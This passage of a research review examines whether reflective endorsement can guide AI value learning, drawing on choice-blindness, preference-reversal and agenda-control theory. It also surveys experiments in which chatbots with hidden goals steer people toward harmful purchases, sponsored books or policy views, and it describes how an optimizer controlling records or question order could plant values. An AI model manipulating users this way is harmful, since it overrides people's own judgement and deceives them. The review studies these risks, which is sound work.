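| Gamble X | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Gamble Y | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Gamble Z | €9 | €9 | €9 |

One random draw determines the column for all three gambles, so a player can see afterwards what the other gamble would have paid. Someone who hates regret may choose Y over X to avoid getting €5 when she could have had €14, and Z over Y to avoid getting €3 instead of €9. Between X and Z, she would most regret getting €9 instead of €24, so she chooses X. Her choices form a cycle, but she has a reason for each. In an earlier experiment with similar gambles, about a fifth of 100 people chose this way.

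With these changes, on average only 61 percent of participants selected a given rule, and 68 percent selected transitivity. Herweg and colleagues call a violation a mistake if the person ends up accepting the rule and following it, and intentional if she ends up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About 70 percent of the violations that fit either description were intentional, as were 73 percent of those involving transitivity.

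Much of the disagreement comes from whom the researchers count. Nielsen and Rehbeck studied revisions only by people who had initially selected the rule. When Herweg and colleagues restricted their data in the same way, the intentional share for transitivity fell from 73 to 43 percent. The wider count may overstate intention, because in about 70 percent of the intentional cases the person had rejected the rule at the start and never changed her mind about it. Some of these people had surely considered the matter, but others may have clicked through the last screens. Under either count, at least a substantial minority saw their cycles and kept them, like the two students who stood by their preference reversals after Lichtenstein and Slovic had explained how a trader could exploit them. A procedure that always removes cycles, on the grounds that people would do so on reflection, would overrule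 these people.

### Defending a choice one did not make

All these experiments gave people an accurate record of what they had chosen. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested what happens when the record is false. They showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In 3 of 15 rounds he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, people failed to notice 87 percent of the swaps at the time, and 70 percent were still undetected after the experiment. Some people explained their choice by mentioning features that only the rejected face had. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

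Indifference might explain why a person accepts a swap between two similar faces, but it is a less convincing explanation for moral opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave 160 people a paper survey on a clipboard that asked how far they agreed with statements about moral principles and current controversies. When a participant turned the page, glue on the back of the clipboard pulled away a slip with some of the statements on it. The same statements were printed underneath, but two had been reversed. One, for example, now said that government surveillance of email should be permitted instead of forbidden. The participant's marks had not moved, so on those two statements they now expressed the opposite of her original answer.

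The experimenter then asked participants to read some of the statements aloud and explain their answers. Sixty-nine percent missed at least one of the two reversals, and 53 percent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Their arguments were often coherent, and someone who read only a transcript of such an interview would have no reason to doubt that the participant held the view she defended.

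Some participants may have noticed the change and been too polite to mention it. *Magic on the Menu*, a review of magic tricks with food and drink, gives this suspicion some support by noting that the swap with faces works better with a live experimenter than on a computer screen, though that may also be because a live performer hides the trick better. But politeness would not easily explain a change in what people prefer afterwards. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that earlier experiments found people liking the swapped option more within seconds of the choice.

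Thomas Strandberg and colleagues looked for longer-lasting changes in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018). They asked 140 people for their opinions on political issues and secretly moved some of the answers to the other side. One group only had to confirm the altered answers, while the other also had to give arguments for them. Participants corrected about half of the alterations. Their attitudes had still shifted towards the false answers when they rated the issues again later in the session and a week later. The shift was considerably larger among those who had given arguments. A second experiment with 232 people had the same results. People with better analytical skills corrected more of the alterations, but people who were more involved in politics did not.

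The larger shift among those who gave arguments is a problem for extrapolation, because asking people to explain their views is an obvious way to get them to reflect, and here it reinforced an error. If an AI system falsely attributes a view to someone, by mistake or on purpose, and then asks her to explain it, she may come to hold that view. Her endorsement on reflection would be sincere, but it would not show that she held the value originally.

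### Philosophers and the order of cases

Better training might make people's judgments more consistent. Professional philosophers spend years comparing cases with principles, which is close to what people are supposed to do in an extrapolation procedure. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested philosophers on moral puzzles in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). One puzzle involves a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one case, a bystander can save them by switching the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, he can save them only by pushing someone into its path. People tend to judge switching the trolley more harshly if they have just judged the pushing case.

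The order of such cases affected philosophers about as much as it affected other academics and the general public. It also affected which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people mostly kept the rule and corrected their choices, whereas which rule the philosophers accepted depended partly on which cases they saw first. Whoever chooses the order of the cases could therefore influence both the judgements and the principle that is supposed to correct them.

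In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. This did not reduce the effects of order or wording. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who reported expertise on the issue or said they had held a stable opinion about it before the experiment. This is troubling for anyone who hopes to use reflective endorsement as a check on an AI system, because people can report a stable opinion and still be influenced by how a question is presented.

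### What people could see

It seems that people can often repair a conflict once they see it, but that thinking harder does little to reveal a hidden one, so the two bodies of evidence are more compatible than they appear. People who revised a cycle in their preferences had the rule and their conflicting choices in front of them. People who defended a reversed opinion had a false record and no reason to suspect it, and philosophers who saw the trolley cases in one order had no record of what they would have said in the other. Revealing such conflicts requires someone to present the cases in the other order or keep the original answer, and this safeguard is lost if the optimizer controls the records.

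Whether reflection repairs an inconsistency probably also depends on the kind of question. Transitivity is an abstract rule that favours no particular gamble, so a person can accept it without giving up anything she cares about. A moral principle implies judgements about particular cases, and someone who dislikes one of those judgements can reject the principle. This makes it easier for her to resist a bad principle, but it also gives an optimizer more ways to steer her towards a given conclusion, since it can start with whichever cases favour that conclusion.

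It is also unclear how long a repair lasts. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants revised their choices within a session of about an hour, and Herweg and colleagues' within about ninety minutes. Neither team brought people back to see whether they still followed the rule. Strandberg and colleagues brought people back after a week and found that the false answers still had an effect. Until someone runs the same follow-up on repaired choices, there is less evidence that those repairs last than that planted opinions can.

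## Experiments in deliberately steering people's choices

Some research teams have tried to steer people to a result picked in advance, as an optimizer would, first in simple games for pennies and later with chatbots that argue for a book, a purchase or a policy. Most of the experiments on preference reversal and reflection had no such target. The steering experiments measured how often people made the choice the designer wanted, so they are the most direct evidence of how much influence a designer can have over people's choices.

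### An adversary trained on simulated people

Training a machine by trial and error to steer people would take far more volunteers than a laboratory can recruit. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, therefore trained theirs on a simulated person. To build the simulation, they took records of people doing a task in the ordinary way and trained a neural network to predict each person's next choice from their earlier choices and the outcomes. Then they froze that network and trained a second one, the adversary, against it. The adversary controlled what the simulated person saw or earned, and it was rewarded when the simulated person behaved as the researchers wanted. After training the adversary on many simulated games, they tested it on real people. In two of the three tasks, the prediction network also received each real person's choices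 as input, so the adversary could adapt to that person during the game.

In the first task, people chose repeatedly between two squares on a screen, then saw a smiling face if they had won a cent or a sad face if they had won nothing. The adversary tried to make them favour one square, which the researchers had picked beforehand. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game, so it could control only their timing. The prediction network was trained on data from 484 people, and the adversary then played against 157 others. On average, they chose the target square 70 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent or so that equal rewards would suggest.

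Broadly, the adversary placed rewards on the target when the person was likely to choose it, and on the other square when she was unlikely to choose that one. She learned from experience that the target paid better, and given that experience she was right to prefer it. The adversary had changed a belief and a habit of clicking, but she wanted money throughout, and the method did not depend on any inconsistency in what she wanted. Inverse reinforcement learning could still easily infer the wrong preferences from her choices. If a value learner assumed she knew that the squares carried equal rewards, it would have to explain her choices by a liking for the target itself.

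The steering also depended on an accurate model of the person. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of what each option pays. That adversary got Q-learning to choose the target 73 percent of the time, but got the network that imitated people to choose it only 58 percent of the time. The adversary trained for people got Q-learning to choose the target only 55 percent of the time.

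The second task tested attention. People pressed the space bar when they saw a common shape and held back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in a tenth of the 350 trials. The adversary chose when the rare shapes appeared, without seeing how anyone responded. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. This effect is small, but the adversary could change only the order of the shapes.

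The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, an investor received 20 units of money and passed some of it to a trustee. The experimenter tripled that amount, and the trustee returned as much as it liked. People played the investor and an adversary the trustee. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first to build trust, then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. Against 209 people, it earned more than a trustee that repaid at random. They trained another adversary to equalize the two players' total earnings, and against 155 people it left a smaller gap in earnings than either the selfish adversary or the random trustee. Investors who faced this second adversary may well have approved of the outcome, but they had no more say in it than the other investors did. No task included a follow-up, so nobody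 knows whether any of these effects outlasted the session.

### The choice engineering competition

The game with the two squares came from a contest that Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, had announced the year before. Entrants had to bias people towards one of two options over 100 choices, again with exactly 25 rewards on each. They could enter a static schedule, fixed in advance, or a dynamic one, a program that placed each reward after seeing the person's earlier choices. The number of possible static schedules is

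$$\binom{100}{25}^2 \approx 6 \times 10^{46}$$

A designer can't test so many schedules on people and therefore needs a theory of what people will do. Dan and Loewenstein compared choice architecture, which relies on psychological rules of thumb, with choice engineering, which uses a mathematical model of the chooser to find the best schedule. In their simulations of a Q-learner, a schedule optimised for Q-learning produced a bias of 64 percent, and a simple rule of thumb (put the target's rewards first and the other option's last) produced 55 percent. A schedule optimised for the wrong model produced only 53 percent.

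The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people, with one entry per person. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) conclude in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that choice engineering was the most successful method. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the best schedule used a model called CATIE and beat the entries based on Q-learning and on intuition. CATIE combines several tendencies, such as following trends and repeating earlier choices.

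Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) report in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* that their entry produced the largest bias in the competition, 69.8 percent. They based the entry on the psychological idea that people like regular patterns enough to stay with an option whose rewards arrive predictably.

The two claims probably refer to different tracks, in which case a mathematical model narrowly won the static track and psychological insight won the dynamic one. The winning psychological entry was dynamic, and comparisons in Shani-Narkiss and colleagues imply that the best static schedule reached about 65 percent. The team's own account, *Behind RaCaS*, adds that one of its static schedules, also built on intuition, reached about 64 percent and was not significantly behind the static winner. Quantitative models are evidently good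 enough to steer people in this game, but a designer without one can do about as well.

The steering reduced the earnings of the players, who were trying to win as much as they could. Those who faced the dynamic winner earned about 25 cents, the same as they would have earned by clicking randomly. The players who divided their choices most evenly between the options earned 28 cents. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cannot say whether people liked the pattern itself, the feeling of control or the lower uncertainty. As people tried the other option less often, they found fewer of its rewards, which gave them a further reason to avoid it.

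### Chatbots with something to sell

The designer controlled the rewards in these games. A chatbot can influence choices only through words, which can change what someone believes about the options, what they pay attention to, or how much they care about each feature.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker on a budget or coping with criticism at work. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones, for example a cheap tracker that needs an expensive subscription. People rated the options, talked to a chatbot for at least ten turns and rated them again. Some talked to a neutral chatbot, and others to one secretly told to promote one of the harmful options.

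In the financial problems, people switched to a harmful option in 61 percent of cases with the manipulative chatbot and 28 percent with the neutral one (the paper's abstract gives 62 and 36 percent). In the emotional problems, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. A third version had both a hidden goal and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature, but it did no better than the one with only a hidden goal. It invented information in about 4 percent of its replies on the financial problems, but relied much more on pleasant talk and diversion. These results exaggerate how precisely the chatbots could steer people, because a switch to any of the three harmful options counted. The choices were hypothetical, and there was no follow-up.

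Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a real book, which they would receive afterwards, and randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books near the top. The rest talked to a chatbot, which either listed the sponsored books first or actively tried to sell them.

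| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Could identify what was promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22% | 3% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 27% | 4% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61% | 18% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 56% | 35% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 41% | 10% |

(Chance alone would give about 20 percent in the first column. The second column averages how accurately people named the promoted books, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no bias.)

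Labels and a warning did not significantly change what people chose. Concealment made the chatbot harder to detect but also less persuasive.

The researchers offered everyone a dollar in place of the book. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant difference between the versions. The researchers then explained the experiment, named the sponsored books and repeated the offer. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points among people whom the chatbot had tried to persuade, and by 1 point among those who had used the search page. Most people who had wanted their book still wanted it after learning how they had come to choose it. They may simply have liked the book. Either way, the result counts against using reflective endorsement as a test of steering, because the sponsored books were selected at random and people endorsed them about as readily as books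 they had chosen without a sales pitch.

A larger project at Google DeepMind found that such effects vary considerably between settings. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. A chatbot argued for one side of a policy, one of two investment funds or one of two food supplements. The comparison group read one-sided cards instead, so the studies measured the effect of a conversation relative to biased reading. On policy and investment, the chatbot changed more people's views than the cards did. On supplements the results were mixed, and in one version the chatbot was less likely than the cards to strengthen a preference people already had. Results in India usually differed from those in Britain and the United States.

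Some of these chatbots had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, while others had only a hidden goal. In the policy studies, the tactics appeared in 30 percent of replies from the instructed chatbots and 9 percent from the others, but both groups changed people's views about equally often. As in Sabour and colleagues' experiment, explicit tactics added little to the chatbots' influence. A safeguard that only searches for manipulative language would therefore miss much of that influence.

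### Persuasion by volume

Comparing chatbots with skilled people gives some idea of how unusual the chatbots' persuasive power is. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) arranged 18,978 text conversations in which an AI system or a person argued for a British policy or asked for a donation. The human persuaders included ordinary volunteers, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had about eight hours of paid preparation and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000.

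The AI systems shifted agreement by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a chat about something neutral. The debaters shifted it by 8.3 points, the canvassers by 6.9 and the ordinary volunteers by 4.7. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have written at each point in their old conversations, but they did not improve significantly. In a separate test, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a canvasser.

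The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gave. It wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the size of the shift very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People could hardly tell which persuaders were giving them false information, and their feeling of having learned a lot was linked as closely to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones.

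This matters for any extrapolation procedure that relies on giving people more information. Someone who has just read 37 claims on one side of a question will probably feel better informed, and in some respects she may be. But the persuader chose the claims, some of them may be false, and feeling better informed doesn't help her tell which.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, 2,782 answered the policy questions again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation. A value learner that records an answer just after the conversation and never asks again will keep acting on an opinion that the person has mostly abandoned.

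### Eight weeks of hints and one open argument

People in these experiments had agreed to a conversation on a set topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could persuade people during everyday use. They built a general-purpose assistant, which 3,160 American voters used for everyday tasks. After four weeks, some participants' assistants began arguing against their views on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants had an ordinary assistant throughout, and some of them had a single conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

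Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. If people were voting on a payment of \$1,500 a month, the covert assistant would have moved about 1 percent of them to the intended side, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would have moved 21 percent. The 21 percent is less remarkable than it looks beside the 13 points for policy arguments in Britain, because it counts people who switched to the intended side, not the change in the average answer, which was about 12 points on a 100-point scale.

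The covert effect was weak partly because the subject rarely came up. Forty percent of the people with the covert assistant never saw it mention a basic income, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create openings. A passing remark is probably also a weak form of persuasion. Among people who did receive an argument, the estimated effect was still less than a fifth of that of the open conversation, and people whose habits gave the assistant more openings did not change their minds more. The persuasion was not entirely hidden, since people with the covert assistant were slightly more likely to think it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

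The finding is reassuring about ordinary chatbots that insert opinions into conversations about other things, but it may be less reassuring for value learning. A system that interviews someone about her values already has her attention and a reason to discuss the subject at length, and the covert assistant had neither. The researchers also deliberately kept their assistant restrained and changed only its instructions, whereas a company could train a model specifically to persuade.

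Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation only immediately afterwards, so it is unknown how long the effect lasts. They did follow up a smaller experiment, in which they paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that secretly favoured it. The shift was 0.17 standard deviations at first and 0.10 three weeks later.

### Who chose the targets

The researchers' choice of target affects what these experiments show about how far people can be steered. Success with a target people were already inclined to accept is weak evidence about harder ones. Hackenburg and colleagues let the debaters vote for the policies they expected to argue most effectively, then had every other persuader, including the AI, argue for the same ones. Velez and colleagues chose a basic income partly because few Americans have firm opinions about it.

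Other studies gave the steering system less help. The sponsored books were a random fifth of the catalogue, so the chatbot could not choose which books to promote. But choosing any book in that fifth counted as a success, and most readers had probably never compared the books. Velez and colleagues had their chatbot argue in both directions. The open conversation moved supporters of a basic income towards opposition and opponents towards support, so on that question at least, the outcome depended on which side the chatbot took.

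Initially opposing a policy gives people only limited protection against persuasion. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48 percent of people who started out against the policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the various human persuaders. In the American study, the open conversation may have had less effect on people with stronger views, but this result depends on the method of analysis.

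None of these experiments targeted people's values. Someone who comes to favour a basic income after reading that it reduces poverty may have cared about poverty all along and changed only her beliefs about the policy. The steering mostly worked through selected experience, one-sided information and some falsehoods, whereas the choice-blindness experiments gave people a false record of their own answers. The people who were steered could have had perfectly consistent preferences, so removing every inconsistency would not have protected them. In each experiment, a person gave the system its target, but systems can also learn to manipulate people from user feedback without being instructed to.

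A direct test of whether people can be steered toward any value would draw values at random from a long list, including ones the participants reject, try to instill them, and check months later whether the participants had adopted them. Researchers are unlikely to run this test. Akbulut and colleagues point out that experimenters cannot defensibly cause participants real harm, and making a kind person indifferent to cruelty for a long time would surely be such a harm.

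## What theorems say about choosing the order of questions

The steering experiments didn't establish how far steering could go, but theorems give an exact answer for one kind of control, choosing the order in which someone compares options. The theorems assume that she answers each question honestly and that the order doesn't change her answers, as it did in the survey about Communist reporters. Even so, the order can determine which option she ends up with. Economists and political scientists proved most of these results for committees, where a majority can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The proofs depend on the pattern of preferences, so they also apply to one person whose preferences have that pattern.

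### Money pumps

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) retells a story from 1955 about a dean who offers a candidate three contracts: a full professorship at \$5,000, an associate professorship at \$5,500 and an assistant professorship at \$6,000. The candidate cares more about prestige when the salaries are close and more about money when they are far apart. She therefore prefers full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. She starts with the full professorship and pays the dean \$20 to swap it for the assistant professorship, \$20 to swap that for the associate professorship, and \$20 to get the full professorship back, so she ends up with her original contract and \$60 less.

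One reply is that she could look ahead. If she knows all three offers in advance, she can see that she would accept the last one, so accepting the second would lead her back to the full professorship she started with. She prefers the assistant professorship to that, so she makes the first trade and refuses the second.

Gustafsson answers with a different set of offers, taken from Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. The dean first offers to leave her alone with the full professorship for \$20. If she refuses, he will offer to swap it for the associate professorship, and if she refuses that too, for the assistant professorship. She knows she would accept the last offer, so at the second she would be choosing between associate and assistant, and would take associate. That makes the first offer a choice between the associate professorship and the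 full professorship minus \$20, so she pays. She could have kept her contract without paying by refusing all three offers, but she correctly predicts that she wouldn't.

She could also resolve at the start to refuse every offer. Gustafsson objects that, at the last offer, she would be turning down a contract she prefers just to stick to an old plan. If making the plan changes her preferences, they are no longer circular, and he counts that as a success for his argument. He accepts that real people do not let anyone money-pump them indefinitely, since he is arguing only that circular preferences are irrational. A theory of steering, however, has to account for what people actually do, and in the trading experiments on preference reversal some people changed their answers after losing money.

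If the dean wanted to influence the candidate's choice instead of taking her money, he could leave her with whichever contract he liked by stopping after one, two or three trades.

### Four flats and a letting agent

Suppose a woman is choosing among four flats, x, y, z and w. She compares them by rent, commute and daylight, and between any two flats she picks the one that is better on at least two of the three. Gustafsson credits a similar example to the mathematician Kenneth May.

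| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | x | y | z | w |
| Commute | z | w | x | y |
| Daylight | w | x | y | z |

She prefers x to y on all three criteria. She also prefers y to z, z to w, and w to x, each by two criteria to one, so her preferences form a cycle. In the two remaining comparisons, she prefers x to z and w to y.

A letting agent wants the renter to take flat y. He shows her two flats at a time and crosses off the one she rejects. He starts with x and w, and she picks w. She then picks z over w, and finally y over z. She ends up with a flat that is more expensive, darker and further from work than x, even though she answered honestly and followed her rule each time. The agent never had to ask her to compare x with y, because she had rejected x in the first round.

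The agent could have produced any of the other results just as easily:

| Order of flats | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| w, z, y, x | z over w | y over z | x over y |
| x, w, z, y | w over x | z over w | y over z |
| y, x, w, z | x over y | w over x | z over w |
| z, y, x, w | y over z | x over y | w over x |

To find an order, he puts the flat he wants her to choose at the end, puts a flat that it beats just before it, and continues backwards in the same way. He has to know her preferences to do this. Swapping the first two flats makes no difference, so there are twelve distinct orders. She ends up with w in five of them, x in three, z in three and y in only one. A random order would therefore rarely lead her to y, but an agent who plans ahead can lead her there every time.

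The agent's power comes from her rule of following the majority of criteria. Suppose she instead answered each question by adding up each flat's positions in the table and choosing the flat with the lower total. The totals are 6 for x, 7 for w, 8 for z and 9 for y, so x would win in all twelve orders.

### Which options an order can reach

In general, an option can win by sequential pairwise choice, under some order, if and only if it belongs to a set called the top cycle. The classic source for this result is Miller (1977), in *Graph-Theoretical Approaches to the Theory of Voting*. *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness* (2021) defines the top cycle as the smallest dominant set, where a set is dominant if each of its members beats every option outside it. When there are no ties and the top cycle has more than one member, a single cycle runs through all of its members.

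An option outside the top cycle cannot win, because a member of the top cycle eventually comes up, and after that only another member can replace it. The agent can make any option inside the top cycle win by first presenting everything outside it, then going backwards around the cycle and finishing with the option he wants.

All four flats in the example are in the top cycle, so the agent can make any of them win by choosing the order of questions. If one option beats all the others, it is the only member of the top cycle and wins whatever the order. *Dealing with incomplete agents' preferences and an uncertain agenda* (2009) calls such an option a Condorcet winner.

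Now suppose the woman moves to another town, where the flats are p, q, r and s.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | p | q | r | s |
| Commute | q | r | p | s |
| Daylight | s | r | p | q |

Here p beats q, q beats r, and r beats p. Each of these three beats s on rent and commute, so the top cycle is p, q and r. The agent can get her to take any of those three, but no order of questions leads to s, which has the best daylight of the four. Whether an option is reachable depends on its place in the pattern of comparisons, which can be a poor guide to how good it is. In the first town, for example, she could end up in y, which was worse than x in every way.

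The agent can still get her to take s if he can add a flat to the list. Suppose he finds a flat t with the highest rent, the shortest commute and more daylight than any flat except s. Then t beats p, q and r on commute and daylight, while s beats t on rent and daylight. He lets her choose among p, q and r in any order, offers t against the winner, and then offers s against t. She takes s. An optimizer that controls which options are on the list can therefore bring about choices that it couldn't by controlling only their order.

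An optimizer can find a suitable order with little computation, even for a long list, because it doesn't have to try every order. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (2015) proves that, for a related procedure in which voters permanently accept or reject each option as it comes up, the computation grows no faster than the number of voters times the square of the number of options.

### When options vary by degree

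Rent and travel time can take many values, so an agent who may propose any combination can offer endlessly many flats like t. The political scientist Richard McKelvey worked out the consequences in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976). In his model, each option is a point in a space with two or more dimensions, and each voter prefers whichever option is closer to their ideal point. Almost always, every point loses a majority vote to some other point, and when that happens, a chain of majority votes leads from any point to any other.

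McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to any continuous preferences, provided that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. He concluded that an agenda can lead to virtually any point, even if there is an alternative that everyone prefers.

The chain moves outwards even in a small case, with three ideal points at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each 2 units from the centre, and the centre as the starting point. A point just under 2 units out, on the far side of one edge, is closer than the centre to the two corners on that edge, so it wins by two votes to one. The next proposal is across the edge furthest from this new point, just short of its mirror image, and wins for the same reason. It is about 3.5 units from the centre, and two more steps of the same kind lead to points about 5.3 and 6.9 units away.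 After these four votes, the result is further from all three ideal points than the starting point was.

McKelvey's theorem guarantees that a path exists but gives no limit on its length. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, found that the length depends on how much the voters disagree. They measure this with the yolk, which in two dimensions is the smallest circle that touches every median line, meaning every line with no more than half of the ideal points on either side. If the yolk has radius $r$ and the starting point is a distance $d$ from its centre, then after $k$ votes the result can be no further from the centre than

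$$d + 2kr$$

In the triangle, $r$ is 1. If $r$ were 0.1, getting 6.9 units out from the centre would take at least 35 votes. But an agenda of at most two votes can reach any point closer to the centre than the starting point.

Limiting the size of each step slows outward movement further. Feld and colleagues give an example with a yolk of radius 1 and a rule that no proposal may be more than 6 units from the last one. Under this rule, a vote can move the outcome outward by at most about 0.6 units from 10 units out and 0.2 units from 30 units out, compared with 2 units without the rule. An optimizer that must move gradually would therefore have trouble reaching extreme results.

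Feld and colleagues also list the conditions that give the agenda setter complete control. The setter must know everyone's preferences, and voters must act on even the slightest preference. They must vote sincerely on each pair, without adjusting their votes to what comes later. The setter must be able to use as many proposals as necessary, however far apart they are. The starting point must also be in the first vote. If it is in the last vote instead, as parliamentary procedure often requires, a proposal can replace it only by beating it directly. If the woman already lived in x and the agent had to compare his winner with x at the end, the only flat that could replace x would be w.

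### A person who looks ahead

The letting agent relied on the woman answering each question as if it were the last. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues study what happens when people foresee the later questions in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022). Their opening example has the same structure as the example of the four flats, but uses different letters. Suppose the woman starts with x and knows that the agent likes y best, then z, then w, and x least.

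If he has to announce a fixed list of offers in advance, she can avoid y by looking ahead. The best he can get is z, by announcing that he will offer z first and then w. She prefers x to z, but she knows that if she keeps x now, she will swap it for w in the next round. So she is choosing between z and w, and she takes z.

The protection disappears if the agent can choose each offer after hearing her last answer. Suppose he has three rounds. In the last round, he would offer her w if she held x, z if she held w, and y if she held z, and she would accept. She can work out that, with two rounds left, holding x leads to z and holding w leads to y. In the first round, he offers her w in exchange for x. Refusing leads to z and accepting leads to y. She prefers y, so she accepts. She ends up with y, which is worse than her original flat on every criterion, even though she foresaw everything correctly.

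Ali and colleagues prove that the agent can get his favourite option from every starting point if, for every other option, there is an alternative that both he and a majority prefer. If preferences are also strict and the list of options is finite, he needs at most one round fewer than the number of options. The condition almost always holds when options are points in a space with three or more dimensions and people prefer points closer to their own favourite. If it fails, there are starting points from which the agent cannot get his favourite.

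The agent also benefits from a deadline. In a version without one, which Ali and colleagues take from earlier work, the process ends only when she rejects an offer or he stops making new ones. Starting from x, he can get only w. She refuses to move from w to z because he would then offer y, and she prefers w to y. An interview about someone's values that adapts to her answers but has a fixed number of questions would give an optimizer the advantages of both flexibility and a deadline.

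### From committees to one mind

An optimizer that controls only the order of questions can lead a person to any option it chooses only if her preferences form a cycle through all the options. She must also accept every step, and the options she rejects must stay rejected. Each of these requirements is doubtful for real people.

Researchers have long disputed whether individuals have such cycles. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued from experiments and theory that many people's economic preferences are not transitive, so utility functions cannot represent them even approximately. The experiments on preference reversal found few true cycles, though cycles were more common with gambles designed to provoke regret.

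Feld and Grofman (1990), in *Voting in One's Head as a Source of Nearly Transitive Individual Preferences*, apply the committee model to a single person. They suggest that people may choose as if by majority vote among several perspectives, each with its own ideal point. A circle like the yolk then describes how much the perspectives disagree. The person must prefer one option to another if it is closer to the circle's centre by more than twice the radius. Feld and Grofman expect the radius to be small for most people. Three options could then form a cycle only if they were about equally far from the centre, so a person's preferences would look almost transitive.

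This prevents sudden moves to a bad option, but not a long series of small ones. As long as the radius is above zero, the chain in McKelvey's theorem still exists, and an extrapolation procedure that moves a person's values step by step, asking for her approval each time, could follow it. But a long outward path would involve many close comparisons, which people answer partly at random. If she chooses the intended option three times in four, a chain of three steps succeeds 42 percent of the time and one of fourteen about 2 percent. An optimizer that can repeat questions or change its route after an unintended answer would do better.

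Memory is a more direct obstacle, and the LessWrong post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* raises it as an objection to money pump arguments in general. The woman about to take y might remember seeing x, which was better in every way. Gustafsson's arguments assume that an option she can no longer get should not affect her decision. That is reasonable if another tenant has taken x, but this justification rarely applies to a value learner, which can always offer an earlier option again.

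Bringing x back stops her from settling on y, but it doesn't tell her what to choose, since w beats x, z beats w and y beats z. Gustafsson discusses a rule that compares all the options at once. It excludes an option if another option beats both it and everything it beats. This rules out y, because x beats y and also beats z, the only flat that y beats. The rule therefore removes the worst result but leaves the choice among x, z and w open. A stricter designer could have the value learner ignore any result that depends on the order of the questions.

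Gaps in preference raise a different problem. The woman who cannot compare a life in music with a life in law might hold an offer from an orchestra that includes an extra ten dollars. She swaps it for a law firm's offer, then swaps that for the orchestra's offer without the ten dollars. She never accepts anything she likes less than what she is holding, but she ends up ten dollars poorer. She didn't have to make the second swap, because keeping the law firm's offer would have been just as reasonable. She can also avoid the loss by remembering what she gave up and refusing anything worse.

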